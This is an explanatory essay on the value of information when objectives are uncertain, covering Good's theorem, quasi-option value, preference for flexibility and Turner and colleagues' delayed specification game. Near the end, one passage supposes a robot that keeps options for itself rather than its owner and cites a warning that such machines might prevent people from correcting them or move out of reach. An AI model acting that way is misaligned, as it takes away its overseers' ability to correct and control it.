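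Now suppose the shop lets her try a free spoonful. It is too small to matter in itself, but it tells her for certain whether she likes durian. If she does, she buys it and gains 98. If she doesn't, she has vanilla and gains 1. Her expected gain is 0.5 × 98 + 0.5 × 1 = 49.5, so the spoonful is worth 41.5 to her in expectation.

A small taste might also mislead her. Suppose it is right 80% of the time, whether or not she likes durian. After a good taste, the probability that she likes durian is 80%, and the durian is worth 0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × (−82) = 62. After a bad taste, it is worth 0.2 × 98 + 0.8 × (−82) = −46, so she has vanilla instead, which is worth 1. The two results are equally likely, so her expected gain is 0.5 × 62 + 0.5 × 1 = 31.5.

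This is 23.5 more than she would expect without the spoonful, but she doesn't gain in every case. There is a 40% chance that she dislikes durian and decides against it after the spoonful, which leaves her 83 better off. There is a 10% chance that she would have loved it but decides against it after the spoonful, which leaves her 97 worse off. On average she gains 0.4 × 83 − 0.1 × 97 = 23.5.

### Where the averaging proof breaks down

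The proof in the previous section assumed that a plan has the same probability of leading to each outcome whichever objective is true. The plan "taste first, and buy durian only if the taste is good" violates this assumption. If a spoonful reliably shows whether the customer likes durian, the plan leads to durian exactly when she does.

The plan leads to durian half the time and vanilla half the time, so under the average objective it scores 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5. She would wrongly conclude that tasting first is worse than ordering durian straight away, which scores 8. The plan also scores 4.5 if the spoonful is only 80% accurate, or no better than chance, because the average objective ignores whether she gets the durian in the cases where she likes it.

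The missing part of the value is a covariance. For any plan, the true expected utility is

Σ_o P(o) ū(o) + Σ_o Cov(1_o, u_θ(o)),

where P(o) is the overall probability of outcome o, ū is the average objective, and 1_o equals 1 if the plan ends in o and 0 if it doesn't. The first sum is the plan's score under the average objective. The second is positive if the plan tends to produce each outcome when that outcome is more valuable than usual. For the perfect spoonful, the covariance for durian is 0.5 × 98 − 0.5 × 8 = 45, and 4.5 + 45 = 49.5. For the 80% spoonful it is 0.5 × 62 − 0.5 × 8 = 27, and 4.5 + 27 = 31.5. Vanilla adds nothing because it is worth 1 under both objectives.

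If no evidence can arrive and nothing else links what happens to the true objective, every covariance is zero and the average objective gives the right score. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) states the same condition for Markov decision processes, that the agent cannot learn more about its reward function.

### Why free evidence never lowers expected value

The spoonful helped in the examples above, and a general proof shows that free evidence can never lower the expected value of a decision. Write U(a, θ) for the expected utility of action a if θ is the true objective, and p for the list of probabilities p(θ). The best value the decision-maker can attain with these probabilities is

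V(p) = max_a Σ_θ p(θ) U(a, θ).

For any single action, the sum is linear in the probabilities. If p is the probability that the customer likes durian, then buying durian is worth 98p − 82(1 − p) = 180p − 82. Plotted against p, this is a rising straight line, while vanilla is a flat line at 1. V(p) follows whichever line is higher, so it is flat until p reaches 83/180, or about 46%, and then climbs. A graph made from the highest of several straight lines is always convex, which means that a straight line drawn between any two points on the graph never passes below the graph.

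In algebra, take any two lists of probabilities p and p′ and a weight λ between 0 and 1. Then

V(λp + (1 − λ)p′) = max_a [ λ Σ_θ p(θ) U(a, θ) + (1 − λ) Σ_θ p′(θ) U(a, θ) ]

≤ λV(p) + (1 − λ)V(p′).

Choosing the best action separately for p and p′, as in the second line, can't be worse than choosing a single action for both, as in the first.

Now suppose that evidence e arrives with probability P(e) and changes the probabilities from p to the posterior p_e. The posteriors always average back to the prior, so Σ_e P(e) p_e = p. This is because P(e) p_e(θ) is the probability that e and θ are both true, and adding that up over all possible e gives p(θ). Convexity then implies

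V(p) = V(Σ_e P(e) p_e) ≤ Σ_e P(e) V(p_e).

The left side is the value of the choice that is best on average, before any evidence arrives. The right side is the value of the best choice after seeing the evidence, averaged over the evidence that might arrive. The difference between them is the value of information.

The graph of V gives the durian figures. A perfectly accurate spoonful moves the probability from 50% to either 0% or 100%, where V is 1 and 98 respectively. At 50%, the line between those two points is at 49.5, while the graph is at 8. An 80% accurate spoonful moves the probability only to 20% or 80%, where V is 1 and 62, so the line between them is at 31.5 in the middle.

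### Good's theorem and its forerunners

Philosophers usually credit this result to the statistician I. J. Good, who published a three-page proof in 1967. He was responding to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, which Torsell (2024) describes in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Ayer imagined someone thinking of betting on a horse. The horse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given everything the bettor knows about the race. According to the theory of probability Ayer was criticising, both numbers are correct relative to their own evidence, so it was unclear why the bettor should prefer the one based on more evidence.

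Good's answer was that a decision based on more evidence has at least as high an expected utility, as long as the evidence is free. His proof uses hypotheses H_i, acts A_j with utility u_ij if H_i is true, and possible results E_k of an experiment. Define

f(j, k) = Σ_i P(H_i) P(E_k | H_i) u_ij,

which is the part of act j's expected utility that comes from cases with result k. We can write these numbers in a table with a row for each act and a column for each result. Someone who chooses before the experiment gets the highest row total. Someone who chooses afterwards gets the highest number in each column, and the sum of those can't be less than any single row total.

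For the 80% accurate spoonful, the durian row is 31 and −23, and the vanilla row is 0.5 and 0.5. The row totals are 8 and 1, so choosing before the spoonful gives 8. The highest numbers in the two columns are 31 and 0.5, so choosing after it gives 31.5.

Ayer had asked why people should use the evidence they already have, whereas Good's theorem is about gathering more. Good replied that we can think of existing evidence as a written record, and that looking at the record is itself an observation that takes almost no effort.

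Several people had found the theorem before Good. In 1986 the philosopher Brian Skyrms discovered a proof in an unpublished two-page note by Frank Ramsey, who had died in 1930. Torsell identifies another early version in a 1931 article by Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician who visited Cambridge in Ramsey's last year. Hosiasson showed that starting with more information never lowers a bettor's total expected gain over a series of bets. Leonard Savage proved the theorem independently in 1954, and Good acknowledged later work by Howard Raiffa, Robert Schlaifer and Dennis Lindley. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, also lists similar results by David Blackwell in 1951 and Ronald Howard in 1966.

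None of these proofs depends on what the hypotheses are about. Good's utilities u_ij already depend on both the act and the true hypothesis, so H₁ could be "it will rain" or "I like durian". The proofs do assume, as Neth explains, that learning doesn't change the available options or the utility function, and that the decision-maker maximises expected utility and is certain she will update her probabilities by the standard rule. A later section discusses what happens when these assumptions fail. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends Good's argument to people whose evidence is uncertain, such as a customer who can't quite decide whether the spoonful tasted good.

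### When evidence is worth nothing

Evidence adds no value if one action is still best after every possible result. In the durian example, if a spoonful has accuracy q, the durian is worth 180q − 82 after a good taste and 98 − 180q after a bad one. The spoonful helps only if a bad taste changes the customer's choice. This happens when 98 − 180q is less than 1, so q must be above 97/180, or about 54%. Above that point, her expected gain is 0.5 × (180q − 82) + 0.5 × 1 = 90q − 40.5.

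| Accuracy of the spoonful | Durian after a good taste | Durian after a bad taste | Best choice after a bad taste | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 8 | durian | 8 |
| 53% | 13.4 | 2.6 | durian | 8 |
| 60% | 26 | −10 | vanilla | 13.5 |
| 80% | 62 | −46 | vanilla | 31.5 |
| 100% | 98 | −82 | vanilla | 49.5 |

The 53% spoonful gives her some evidence about her taste. A bad result lowers the value of the durian from 8 to 2.6, but she should still buy it.

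Evidence has no value exactly when at least one act is among the best after every result. Torsell writes that evidence has positive value unless the set of best acts is the same after every result, which is slightly too strong. If the accuracy is exactly 97/180, durian is the only best choice after a good taste, but durian and vanilla tie after a bad one. The two sets differ, yet the spoonful has no value because the customer can buy durian in both cases.

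The accuracy required also depends on the prior. If the customer starts out 90% sure that she likes durian, a bad taste should change her choice only if the spoonful is more than about 91% accurate. Large differences in value don't make evidence useful on their own. If the durian were worth a net 98 or 3, instead of 98 or −82, she would be just as unsure of her taste, but she would prefer durian to vanilla in both cases, so even a perfectly accurate spoonful would be worthless.

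Pieces of evidence can be valuable together even when each is worthless alone. Russell and Song note in *Decision Networks and VPI*, their slides for a Berkeley course, that the value of information usually isn't additive. Suppose the customer has two friends who have tried durian, and each friend's opinion has a 53% chance of matching her own, independently of the other's. One opinion is worth nothing, as in the table. But if both friends dislike durian, the probability that she likes it falls to 44%, and she should choose vanilla. Hearing from both friends is worth about 0.94 to her. A decision-maker who valued each opinion separately would wrongly ignore both.

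### Treating the preference as a hidden fact

The average objective fails because it discards the connection between the evidence and the true preference. Russell and Norvig restore this connection by adding a variable called LikesDurian, which is true or false with equal probability. Utility now depends on both the ice cream and this variable. Durian is worth 98 if LikesDurian is true and −82 if it is false, and vanilla is worth 1 in either case. The customer knows this utility function completely, but she doesn't know one fact about herself, which is whether she likes durian. The spoonful is evidence about that fact, just as dark clouds are evidence of rain.

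The same method works for a long series of choices. It turns a Markov decision process with an unknown reward function into a partially observable one (a POMDP) with a known reward function, as follows:

1. Each state becomes a pair (s, θ), where s is the physical state and θ is the true preference.
2. The physical state changes with the same probabilities as before, and θ stays the same.
3. The reward for taking action a in state (s, θ) is R(s, a; θ). This is a single known function, although one of its inputs is hidden.
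4. The decision-maker sees s but not θ, and may also see signals whose probabilities depend on θ.

In the doctor's problem from the first section, θ is how much her patient values a longer life relative to a more comfortable one. His answers to her questions and his complaints about the first treatment she tries are signals. In talk slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Russell summarises the method as a "reduction to POMDP in [s,θ]". In the slides, the signals are the actions of a person who behaves roughly according to θ while a robot watches.

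There is an equivalent method that keeps the idea of an average. Let H_t be everything the decision-maker has observed by step t. Then for any policy,

E[ Σ_t γᵗ R(S_t, A_t; θ) ] = E[ Σ_t γᵗ Σ_θ p(θ | H_t) R(S_t, A_t; θ) ].

The inner sum on the right is the average reward under the posterior probabilities at that point instead of the prior. The two sides are equal because the decision-maker chooses A_t using only what she has seen, H_t, so once we know H_t, we learn nothing more about θ from her action. A customer whose 80% accurate spoonful tasted bad should therefore value the durian at −46, and one whose spoonful tasted good should value it at 62.

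A decision-maker has to plan for future updates to her average, as well as make them when evidence arrives. Suppose the shop charges $1 for a perfect spoonful. A customer who acts on her current average and assumes it will never change would expect 8 from ordering durian now and 7 from paying for a spoonful and then ordering durian. She would refuse the spoonful, even though she would use the information properly if she were given it. A customer who plans ahead knows that her average for durian will become either 98 or −82, so she values the spoonful plan at 49.5 − 1 = 48.5. Calculating the best plan this way can be very hard when there are many steps, as a later section discusses.

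### Why no fixed ranking of outcomes is enough

Averaging with the prior gives the wrong objective, and no other fixed objective that ranks only the final outcomes can correctly replace it. The customer strictly prefers durian to vanilla after a good taste, and vanilla to durian after a bad one. A utility function that gave each ice cream one number would have to rank durian both above and below vanilla.

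Evidence about the world also reverses people's choices, but a fixed ranking of outcomes can explain this. In an example from Russell and Song, someone is deciding whether to take an umbrella when there is a 70% chance of sun. Leaving it at home is worth 100 in the sun and 0 in the rain. Taking it is worth 20 in the sun, because it makes her feel stupid, and 70 in the rain. Without a forecast she should leave it, for an expected 70. A bad forecast lowers the probability of sun to 34%, and then taking it is worth 53 and leaving it is worth 34. A free forecast raises her expected utility from 70 to 76.4. The forecast changes only how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. She still ranks the outcomes in the same order, with staying dry without an umbrella best and getting wet worst.

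This explanation works for the durian if the outcomes are "eating durian and enjoying it" and "eating durian and hating it". It fails if the outcome is just "eating durian", because buying the fruit leads to that outcome for certain, whatever the spoonful tasted like. Adding the hidden variable separates enjoying the durian from hating it, which makes the durian problem formally the same as the umbrella problem.

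Another solution is to assign values to whole histories. The customer with an 80% accurate spoonful could give 62 to "good taste, then durian", −46 to "bad taste, then durian", and 1 to vanilla after either taste. If she maximises the expected value of these numbers, she makes all the right choices, including tasting first. The posterior-average formula shows that this is always possible, because the inner sum on its right side is a known function of the history and the action.

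The existence of such a ranking isn't very informative, however, because for any behaviour there is a ranking of histories that reproduces it. For example, someone who bought durian only after a bad taste would be maximising a utility function that gives 1 to histories in which she does that and 0 to all others. The ranking is useful only if its numbers come from a prior, a model of the evidence and a utility function for each candidate preference. Writing the ranking out directly would also be very hard. An assistant that asks ten yes-or-no questions can receive 1,024 sequences of answers, and the designer would have to assign a value to every action after each one.

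The histories must also include how the evidence came about. If the customer pours so much syrup on the spoonful that any flavour would taste good, the good taste is no longer evidence that she likes durian. The correct value of "syrup, good taste, then durian" is 8, the same as with no spoonful. A table that ignored the syrup and gave her 62 for any good taste would give her a reason to pour it every time.

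### Is uncertainty about objectives special?

*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* claims that a machine's uncertainty about its true objective will produce "qualitatively new modes of behaviour". A sceptic could reply that nothing here is new. The hidden variable turns uncertainty about an objective into uncertainty about a fact, which decision theorists have long known how to handle. The behaviours are familiar too. Russell and Song illustrate the value of information with an oil company that drills test wells, a doctor who orders a blood test and a pedestrian who looks before crossing the road.

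Research on preference elicitation supports the sceptic. Chajewska and Koller used ordinary density estimation to estimate patients' utilities from other people's answers. They assumed that the population contains several groups of people with similar preferences, and that utilities within each group follow a bell-shaped distribution. They then needed far fewer questions to learn a new patient's utilities. They could use the same statistical methods for preferences as for, say, blood pressure.

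Russell's own account also implies that the machine's highest-level objective is not really uncertain. *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* considers a robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning. The robot should learn that she wants coffee, but it shouldn't start wanting coffee itself. Its objective of serving her stays fixed, and its uncertainty concerns a fact about her.

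But Russell's main comparison is with machines that have a definite objective from the start. A robot whose fixed goal is to deliver coffee might ask where the coffee is, but would have no reason to ask whether anyone wants it. If its owner says "I've gone off coffee", the robot learns nothing relevant to its goal, except perhaps that she may get in the way. If the robot is instead uncertain about what she wants, the same remark can change what it should do. A designer who uses the average objective removes this difference. The approach is therefore new compared with how AI researchers usually build machines, although its mathematics is standard in decision theory.

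The economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot show how both views can be right. In their theory of adaptive utility, a consumer's utility function has an unknown parameter, and she updates her probabilities for it as she consumes things. This is ordinary Bayesian statistics, but it produces behaviour that looks strange in the usual theory of the consumer. She might buy a banana once and never again, although neither her income nor any price has changed. An economist who assumed that she already knew her tastes would have to conclude that they had changed or that she was inconsistent. Under adaptive utility, her tastes stayed the same and she learned what they were.

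Preferences are also harder to learn about than most facts, for two reasons. The first is the problem of scale from the previous section. Rain is measured in the same units under every hypothesis about the weather, but averaging over preferences requires a common scale for rewards under different hypotheses, which the hidden-variable method assumes when it specifies R(s, a; θ). The second is that preferences are hard to check. A forecaster can see the next day whether it rained, but someone who has inferred a friend's preferences can check them only against more of the friend's words and choices, and interpreting those requires the same assumptions about how people express what they want. The value-of-information theorem still holds despite these problems, but they affect the numbers used to apply it.

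### Experiences nobody can imagine beforehand

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* that some uncertainty about our own preferences differs from ordinary uncertainty. She calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches us something we could learn only by having that type of experience. Someone who has never eaten Vegemite, a salty yeast spread, doesn't know what it will taste like to her. So she can't know how much she would value it, and she needs that value to calculate an expected utility.

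Richard Pettigrew defends the standard theory in *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I*. He starts with a room in which a visitor will either receive or lose £5. It is more natural to say that she knows her utility for money but doesn't know what is in the room than to say that she doesn't know her utility for entering it. Pettigrew suggests describing Vegemite the same way, with a separate state of the world for each way it might taste.

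This works if Vegemite resembles something the person has already eaten and she just doesn't know what. It fails if the taste is completely new to her, since she can't list possibilities that she can't imagine. Pettigrew answers that she doesn't need to. The expected utility of an action A can be written as

V(A) = Σ_u u × p(the utility of A is u),

which requires probabilities only for the utility numbers and not for the tastes behind them. She can narrow these down by common sense. However bad Vegemite is, it will be better than severe pain, and however good it is, it won't be as good as seeing someone she loves happy.

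In one of Pettigrew's examples, eating Vegemite has five equally likely utilities for someone: −100, −50, 10, 20 and 30. Their average is −18, so if not eating it is worth 0, she should not eat it. But if she could first try a dab that is too small to matter and reveals which utility is right, she would eat the Vegemite only in the three good cases, and her expected utility would be (10 + 20 + 30)/5 = 12. The value-of-information theorem applies even though she can't imagine any of the tastes. To work out the value of a dab that might mislead her, she would also need to know how likely the dab is to taste good given each possible utility, which Pettigrew's formula doesn't provide.

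Other people's experiences are evidence too. Paul worries that their testimony is unreliable in important cases, because parents are under pressure to say they are happy with their choice. Pettigrew replies that Bayesians can allow for this. Suppose that 90% of people who are glad to be parents say so, and that 60% of those who regret it also say they are glad. If someone thinks she is equally likely to end up in either group, hearing one parent say he is glad should raise her probability of being glad only from 50% to 60%, even if she is sure that her reaction would match his. She also has to decide which parents are similar enough to her to be informative. Pettigrew grants that this is difficult, but points out that doctors face the same problem when they use earlier patients' reactions to a drug to predict the next patient's.

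In the comments below the post, Paul accepts that decision theory can handle Vegemite this way, but objects that the answer isn't good enough when someone's whole way of life is at stake. If a number is all we can have, the range of possible numbers is huge, and choosing to have a child becomes much like rolling a die. If we need to understand what the number stands for in lived experience, we can't do so in advance. She argues that people learn nothing about the utilities by imagining how they would react to being parents, which is how they usually try to escape this problem. Pettigrew accepts that a number is all we can have and thinks that the uncertainty, though large, is of a familiar kind.

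His reply succeeds as a defence of the mathematics. Paul's best examples are hard mainly because no good evidence is available before the decision. Someone unsure about Vegemite can taste a little first, but someone deciding whether to have a child can't try being a parent beforehand. Babysitting and talking to parents help a little, and after that she has to average over her remaining uncertainty. According to the theory, this is the best she can do, and Paul's complaint is that it is a poor basis for such a big decision.

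Another commenter objects to the idea that someone can be unsure of her own utilities. On the traditional view, preferences come first and a utility function only summarizes them numerically. Someone who doesn't know her utility for Vegemite would therefore have no settled preference about it, which violates the axiom that a rational person can compare any two options. Paul replies that utilities are psychologically real and that the person lacks the experience she needs to form the preference. This dispute matters for the diner and the prospective parent, but much less for the doctor or the cake buyer, who are unsure about somebody else's preferences. Those preferences may be settled even on the traditional view.

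Pettigrew thinks the standard theory needs extending for what Paul calls personally transformative experiences, which change what a person values. Someone might now value her friends' company more than that of a child she doesn't have, and know that this would reverse if she became a parent. She may be certain of both sets of preferences. We can represent the change in a POMDP by letting θ change along with the physical state, but we still have to decide whether R should use her present preferences or her later ones. Having the child may count as a loss under the first and a gain under the second. More evidence about what she wants at either time won't settle which preferences R should use.

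## How does evidence expected later change the right choice now?

The durian customer in the previous section could get evidence by tasting, but other decision-makers can only wait for it. Suppose a gardener is looking after a garden for an owner who is at sea and can't be reached. She will come home in a year and tell him what she wants. He can't bring her back sooner, but her return should already affect what he does today, because some things he could do now would make her answer useless.

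### Whether to fell the pear tree

A large pear tree shades the lawn. Felling it is worth 1 a year to the owner from then on if she would rather have sun, and −0.8 a year if she loves the tree. With a discount factor of 0.9, these amounts add up to 10 and −8. The gardener thinks there is a 60% chance that she wants sun, so the expected value of felling the tree now is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8.

If he waits, he will fell the tree only if she asks him to. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.6 × 10 = 5.4, and he should leave the tree alone for now.

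A gardener who planned with the average objective would fell the tree today. He would value felling at 2.8 whenever it happened, so felling in a year would be worth only 0.9 × 2.8 = 2.52. The owner's answer raises the value of waiting from 2.52 to 5.4, so the evidence adds 2.88.

In general, suppose an irreversible change brings a gain of b with probability p and a loss of c otherwise. Waiting for the answer is better than acting now if

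(1 − p)c > (1 − γ)pb.

The left side is the expected loss avoided by waiting (3.2 in the garden example), and the right side is the expected gain given up by delaying (0.6). With the same gain, loss and discount factor, the gardener should fell the tree at once only if he is more than 89% sure that the owner wants sun, whereas 44% would be enough if no answer were coming.

Waiting is no longer the better choice when the discount factor falls below 2.8/6, or about 0.47. A discount factor that low means a year's delay removes more than half of the value of felling the tree.

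The owner might also stay away longer than planned. Suppose she comes home next year with probability q, and the gardener fells the tree at that point if she doesn't. Waiting is then worth 2.52 + 2.88q, which is more than 2.8 if q is above about 9.7%. If she still isn't back after a year, he faces the same choice again, so he should keep waiting as long as her chance of returning in the next year stays above that figure.

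### Quasi-option value

Economists studied this problem in decisions about wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area irreversibly when its future benefits are uncertain. They showed that the chance to learn about those benefits adds value to preserving the area, even for someone who is risk-neutral. Economists call this added value quasi-option value. Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls Arrow and Fisher's case "independent learning" because the information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. The gardener's case is also independent learning, since the owner will come home whatever the gardener does to the tree.

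The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, explains in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that quasi-option value requires irreversibility as well as uncertainty and a chance to learn. Suppose an awning, rather than a tree, shades the lawn, and the gardener can take it down and put it back without any loss. He should take it down today. The owner then gets an average of 0.28 in the first year and whatever she prefers after that, for a total of 0.28 + 5.4 = 5.68. Acting on the average objective is right for the first year because he can correct any mistake later. If putting the awning back would mean a loss of more than about 0.78, he should leave it up until she returns.

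*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) separates two reasons to postpone a project. Quasi-option value is the gain from learning, given that the decision-maker postpones. "Simple option value" is the gain from still being able to carry out the project later, even without learning anything. For the pear tree, the quasi-option value is 2.88 and the simple option value is 2.52. The gardener should fell the tree now only if the present value of doing so is greater than the sum of the two. That present value is 2.8 and the sum is 5.4, so the gardener should wait.

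Leaving out the simple option value can lead to the wrong choice. In one of Traeger's examples, an investment costs 1 and pays back either 4 or 0 with equal probability, so investing now is worth 1 on average. Waiting is worth 1.5γ, where γ is the discount factor, so the investor should wait if γ is above ⅔. This value combines a quasi-option value of ½γ with a simple option value of γ. Counting only the quasi-option value would always favor investing immediately, because ½γ is always less than 1.

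A positive quasi-option value doesn't by itself justify waiting. With a discount factor of 0.4, the yearly amounts of 1 and −0.8 add up to only about 1.67 and −1.33, so felling the tree now is worth about 0.47. Learning the owner's answer would still add about 0.21 to the value of leaving the tree, but waiting would be worth only 0.4 in total, so the gardener should fell it now. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck instead measure how much is gained by being able to wait and learn rather than having to decide now or never. For the pear tree this gain is 5.4 − 2.8 = 2.6, but it falls to zero with a discount factor of 0.4. Traeger recommends their measure as the simpler decision rule, and quasi-option value for showing how much of the benefit comes from learning.

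The uncertain benefits of a wild area depend partly on facts about nature and partly on what people will want. Beltratti and co-authors (1998) note that over a few decades people in industrial countries seem to have begun to value clean air, biodiversity and rainforests much more, and that their values may change further. They think this matters for decisions now about climate change, species and nuclear waste, because most of the effects will fall on future generations. A government that preserves a forest now lets future generations, whose preferences it can't yet know, decide whether to keep it.

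### Preference for flexibility

The economist Tjalling Koopmans tried to describe this kind of caution in *On Flexibility of Future Preference* (1962). He imagined a development planner who gives up some satisfaction now to "leave open more doors in the future". The planner might build machinery that can make many kinds of goods, even though more specialised machinery would be cheaper if he knew which goods people would want.

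For example, suppose people will want either bicycles or radios, with equal probability. A plant that makes the right product is worth 10, and one that makes the wrong product is worth 2. A flexible plant, which can switch products once people's preferences are known, costs 2 extra. A specialised plant is worth 6 on average, while the flexible one is worth 10 − 2 = 8. A planner who uses the average objective would value each product at 6, and so would value the flexible plant at only 6 − 2 = 4.

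Koopmans thought the idea would be difficult to formalise. Kreps did so in 1979 with the restaurant menus described in the first section. His theorem concerns someone who ranks all possible menus made from a finite list of dishes. The ranking must be complete and transitive, which means that she can compare any two menus and her comparisons never go round in a circle. It must also satisfy two further axioms:

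1. A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it.
2. If adding certain dishes to a menu doesn't improve it, adding them to a larger menu that contains the first one doesn't improve that either.

To see why the second axiom is reasonable, suppose that adding chicken to a menu of fish and steak doesn't improve it for a diner. Then no mood would make her prefer chicken to both fish and steak. Adding pasta to the menu doesn't change that, so adding chicken to a menu of fish, steak and pasta won't improve it either.

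Kreps proved that a ranking satisfies these conditions exactly when it is possible to find a list of future tastes s, and utilities U(b, s) for each dish b under each taste, such that the value of a menu x is

V(x) = Σ_s max_{b in x} U(b, s).

The diner acts as if she will first find out her taste and then order the best dish for it. If she planned with the average objective, she would instead value the menu at max_{b in x} Σ_s U(b, s), the value of the dish that is best on average. A menu with both fish and steak would then be worth exactly as much to her as the better of the two on its own, so she would never pay extra to have both.

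The theorem establishes that such a list of tastes exists, but the list isn't unique. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, give an example of someone who always prefers a longer menu and is indifferent between menus of the same length. With three dishes, both of these lists of tastes explain her choices:

| Dish | Taste A1 | Taste A2 | Taste A3 | Taste B1 | Taste B2 | Taste B3 |
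|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Steak | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Pasta | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

On list A, menus with one, two and three dishes are worth 4, 5 and 6. On list B they are worth 3, 5 and 6, which gives the same ranking. But she is always indifferent between her two less preferred dishes on list A and never on list B. An observer who knew all her choices between menus couldn't tell which list was right.

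Dekel and colleagues solve this by adding gambles to the menus. Suppose a menu lets her choose fish or a dish decided by a coin toss between steak and pasta. Adding a second gamble, between fish and steak, leaves the menu's value at 5 on list A. On list B it raises the value from 4.5 to 5, because the new gamble is the best choice under taste B2. If each future taste follows expected utility, essentially only one list of tastes fits her preferences over menus of gambles.

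Gambles don't solve the problem from the first section, that a likely but mild craving and an unlikely but strong one lead to the same menu choices. For a diner who normally has steak, an 80% chance that fish will be better by 1 and a 20% chance that it will be better by 4 both add 0.8 to the value of a menu with fish. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, solve this by also using what she later orders, which would be fish on 80% of evenings in the first case and 20% in the second. They prove that her menu choices and orders together determine both the probabilities and the utilities, as long as her orders match her expectations. That means she sometimes orders each dish she valued having on the menu, and doesn't regularly prefer one she thought added nothing to it. The data can also reveal mistakes. If she insists on restaurants that serve salad but always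 orders steak, she was probably wrong to expect a taste for salad.

### The delayed specification game

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, apply the same reasoning to a machine that will learn its true objective later. They use an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share the person's reward but only the person knows the reward function. In their version, the "delayed specification" game, both can see the state of the world. The person gives no evidence about the reward function until a random time, then states it completely. The machine can't affect when this happens, and the statement has no other effect on the world. Turner and colleagues compare the machine to an Uber driver without a passenger, who should wait within easy reach of likely customers.

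Once the machine knows the reward function, it should follow the best policy for it. Until then, it should maximise the expected value of

Σ_{i<t} γⁱ R̄_i + γᵗ V̄*(s_t).

Here R̄_i is the average reward at step i, and s_t is the state of the world when the machine learns the true reward function. V̄*(s) is the value of state s to a machine that knows the objective, averaged over the objectives that might be true. The proof splits the total reward at time t. Before t, the machine's behaviour can't depend on which reward function is true, so averaging the reward functions is valid. After t, the machine chooses the best policy for each reward function separately, so the average must be over the results of those choices.

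In the garden example, t is one year. If the tree is still standing when the owner returns, she can have whatever she prefers, so V̄* is 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the tree has been felled, no choice remains, so V̄* is 2.8. Waiting scores 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, and felling scores 0.28 + 0.9 × 2.8 = 2.8, as before.

The formula contains both parts of Russell's claim. If t is so far away that discounting makes the second term negligible, the machine does best by maximising the average reward. If every state has the same average reward, the first term makes no difference and the machine should only try to keep valuable options open.

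Finding the best policy for a partially observable problem is usually very hard, but Turner and colleagues show that it becomes much easier if the person has the same chance p of revealing the reward function at every step. The machine can then treat the problem as an ordinary Markov decision process with a reward of (1 − p)R̄(s) + pV̄*(s) in each state and a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. The more likely the person is to reveal the reward function soon, the more weight the machine gives to keeping its options open.

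They tested the criterion on two small grid worlds, where a simulated robot had to reach a goal. In one, the quickest route pushed a crate into a corner, where the robot couldn't retrieve it. In the other, the robot could bump into a person pacing back and forth. They compared a robot that maximised only the reward for reaching the goal with one that used attainable utility preservation (AUP). AUP penalises actions that, compared with doing nothing, change how well the robot could pursue a set of randomly chosen goals. Each robot followed its own policy for ten steps and then switched to the best policy for a "true" reward function that it hadn't seen.

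With 1,000 random reward functions, the AUP robot did better in 78% of cases in the crate world, but only 49% in the world with the pacing person. Turner and colleagues don't know why the results differ. One possible reason is that bumping into someone barely limits where the robot can go afterwards, so it rarely matters under a random reward function.

Another reward function gave 1 for being at the goal and −2 for causing the side effect. Under it, the AUP robot beat the ordinary one by 472 points in the crate world and 495 in the other. With that reward function reversed, so that the robot should avoid the goal and cause the side effect, the AUP robot lost by only 2 and 20 points. It had kept the ability to pursue either objective and gave up few points by doing so.

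These results support the criterion as a measure of caution in simple environments, but they don't show that AUP is the best policy by that criterion. AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses, while the formula treats gains as good. Turner and colleagues say they haven't derived any existing method as a solution to their game.

### Side effects and a person's options

A machine using an average objective can cause serious side effects even if those effects matter under every candidate objective. Suppose a robot carrying boxes through a hall would wreck an old wardrobe by taking the shortest route. The owner is equally likely to treasure the wardrobe, valuing it at 4, or to want it gone, valuing it at −4. Its average value is 0, so a robot using the average objective wouldn't take even a tiny detour to save it.

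If the owner will say next year what she thinks of the wardrobe, and the robot can easily remove it then, saving it is worth 0.9 × (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0) = 1.8. The robot should therefore take any detour that reduces value by less than 1.8, and it doesn't need a separate rule against breaking things. But if its prior gave no chance to the owner liking the wardrobe, it would take no detour.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* calls this kind of caution "minimally invasive" behaviour. Russell adds that a machine which knows nothing about a person's preferences will still take "empowering" actions that give her more options. This goes further than the delayed specification game, where V̄* measures what the machine can achieve. In the game, preserving the machine's options also preserves the person's, because the machine always does what she wants once it knows what that is. But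 in practice, a robot could preserve its own options and not the owner's, for example by keeping the wardrobe safe in a locked room that only the robot can open. Turner and colleagues warn that a machine which tries to preserve its abilities might also prevent people from correcting it, or go somewhere they can't easily reach it.

More options aren't always better for the person either. Dekel and colleagues drop Kreps's first axiom for most of their analysis, because people sometimes want to commit themselves in advance to avoid temptation, gain an advantage, or escape the effort of comparing a long list. For example, an assistant that keeps cake in the house in case its dieting owner changes her mind gives her an option she would rather not have.

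### When waiting is the costlier mistake

So far, we have assumed that the tree can still be felled after the owner comes home. Suppose instead that the only tree surgeon who can do the job may retire before then. If the probability that the surgeon will still be working is r, waiting is worth 5.4r, and the gardener should have the tree felled now if r is below about 52%. If he waits, he will still learn what the owner wants, but he may not be able to act on it.

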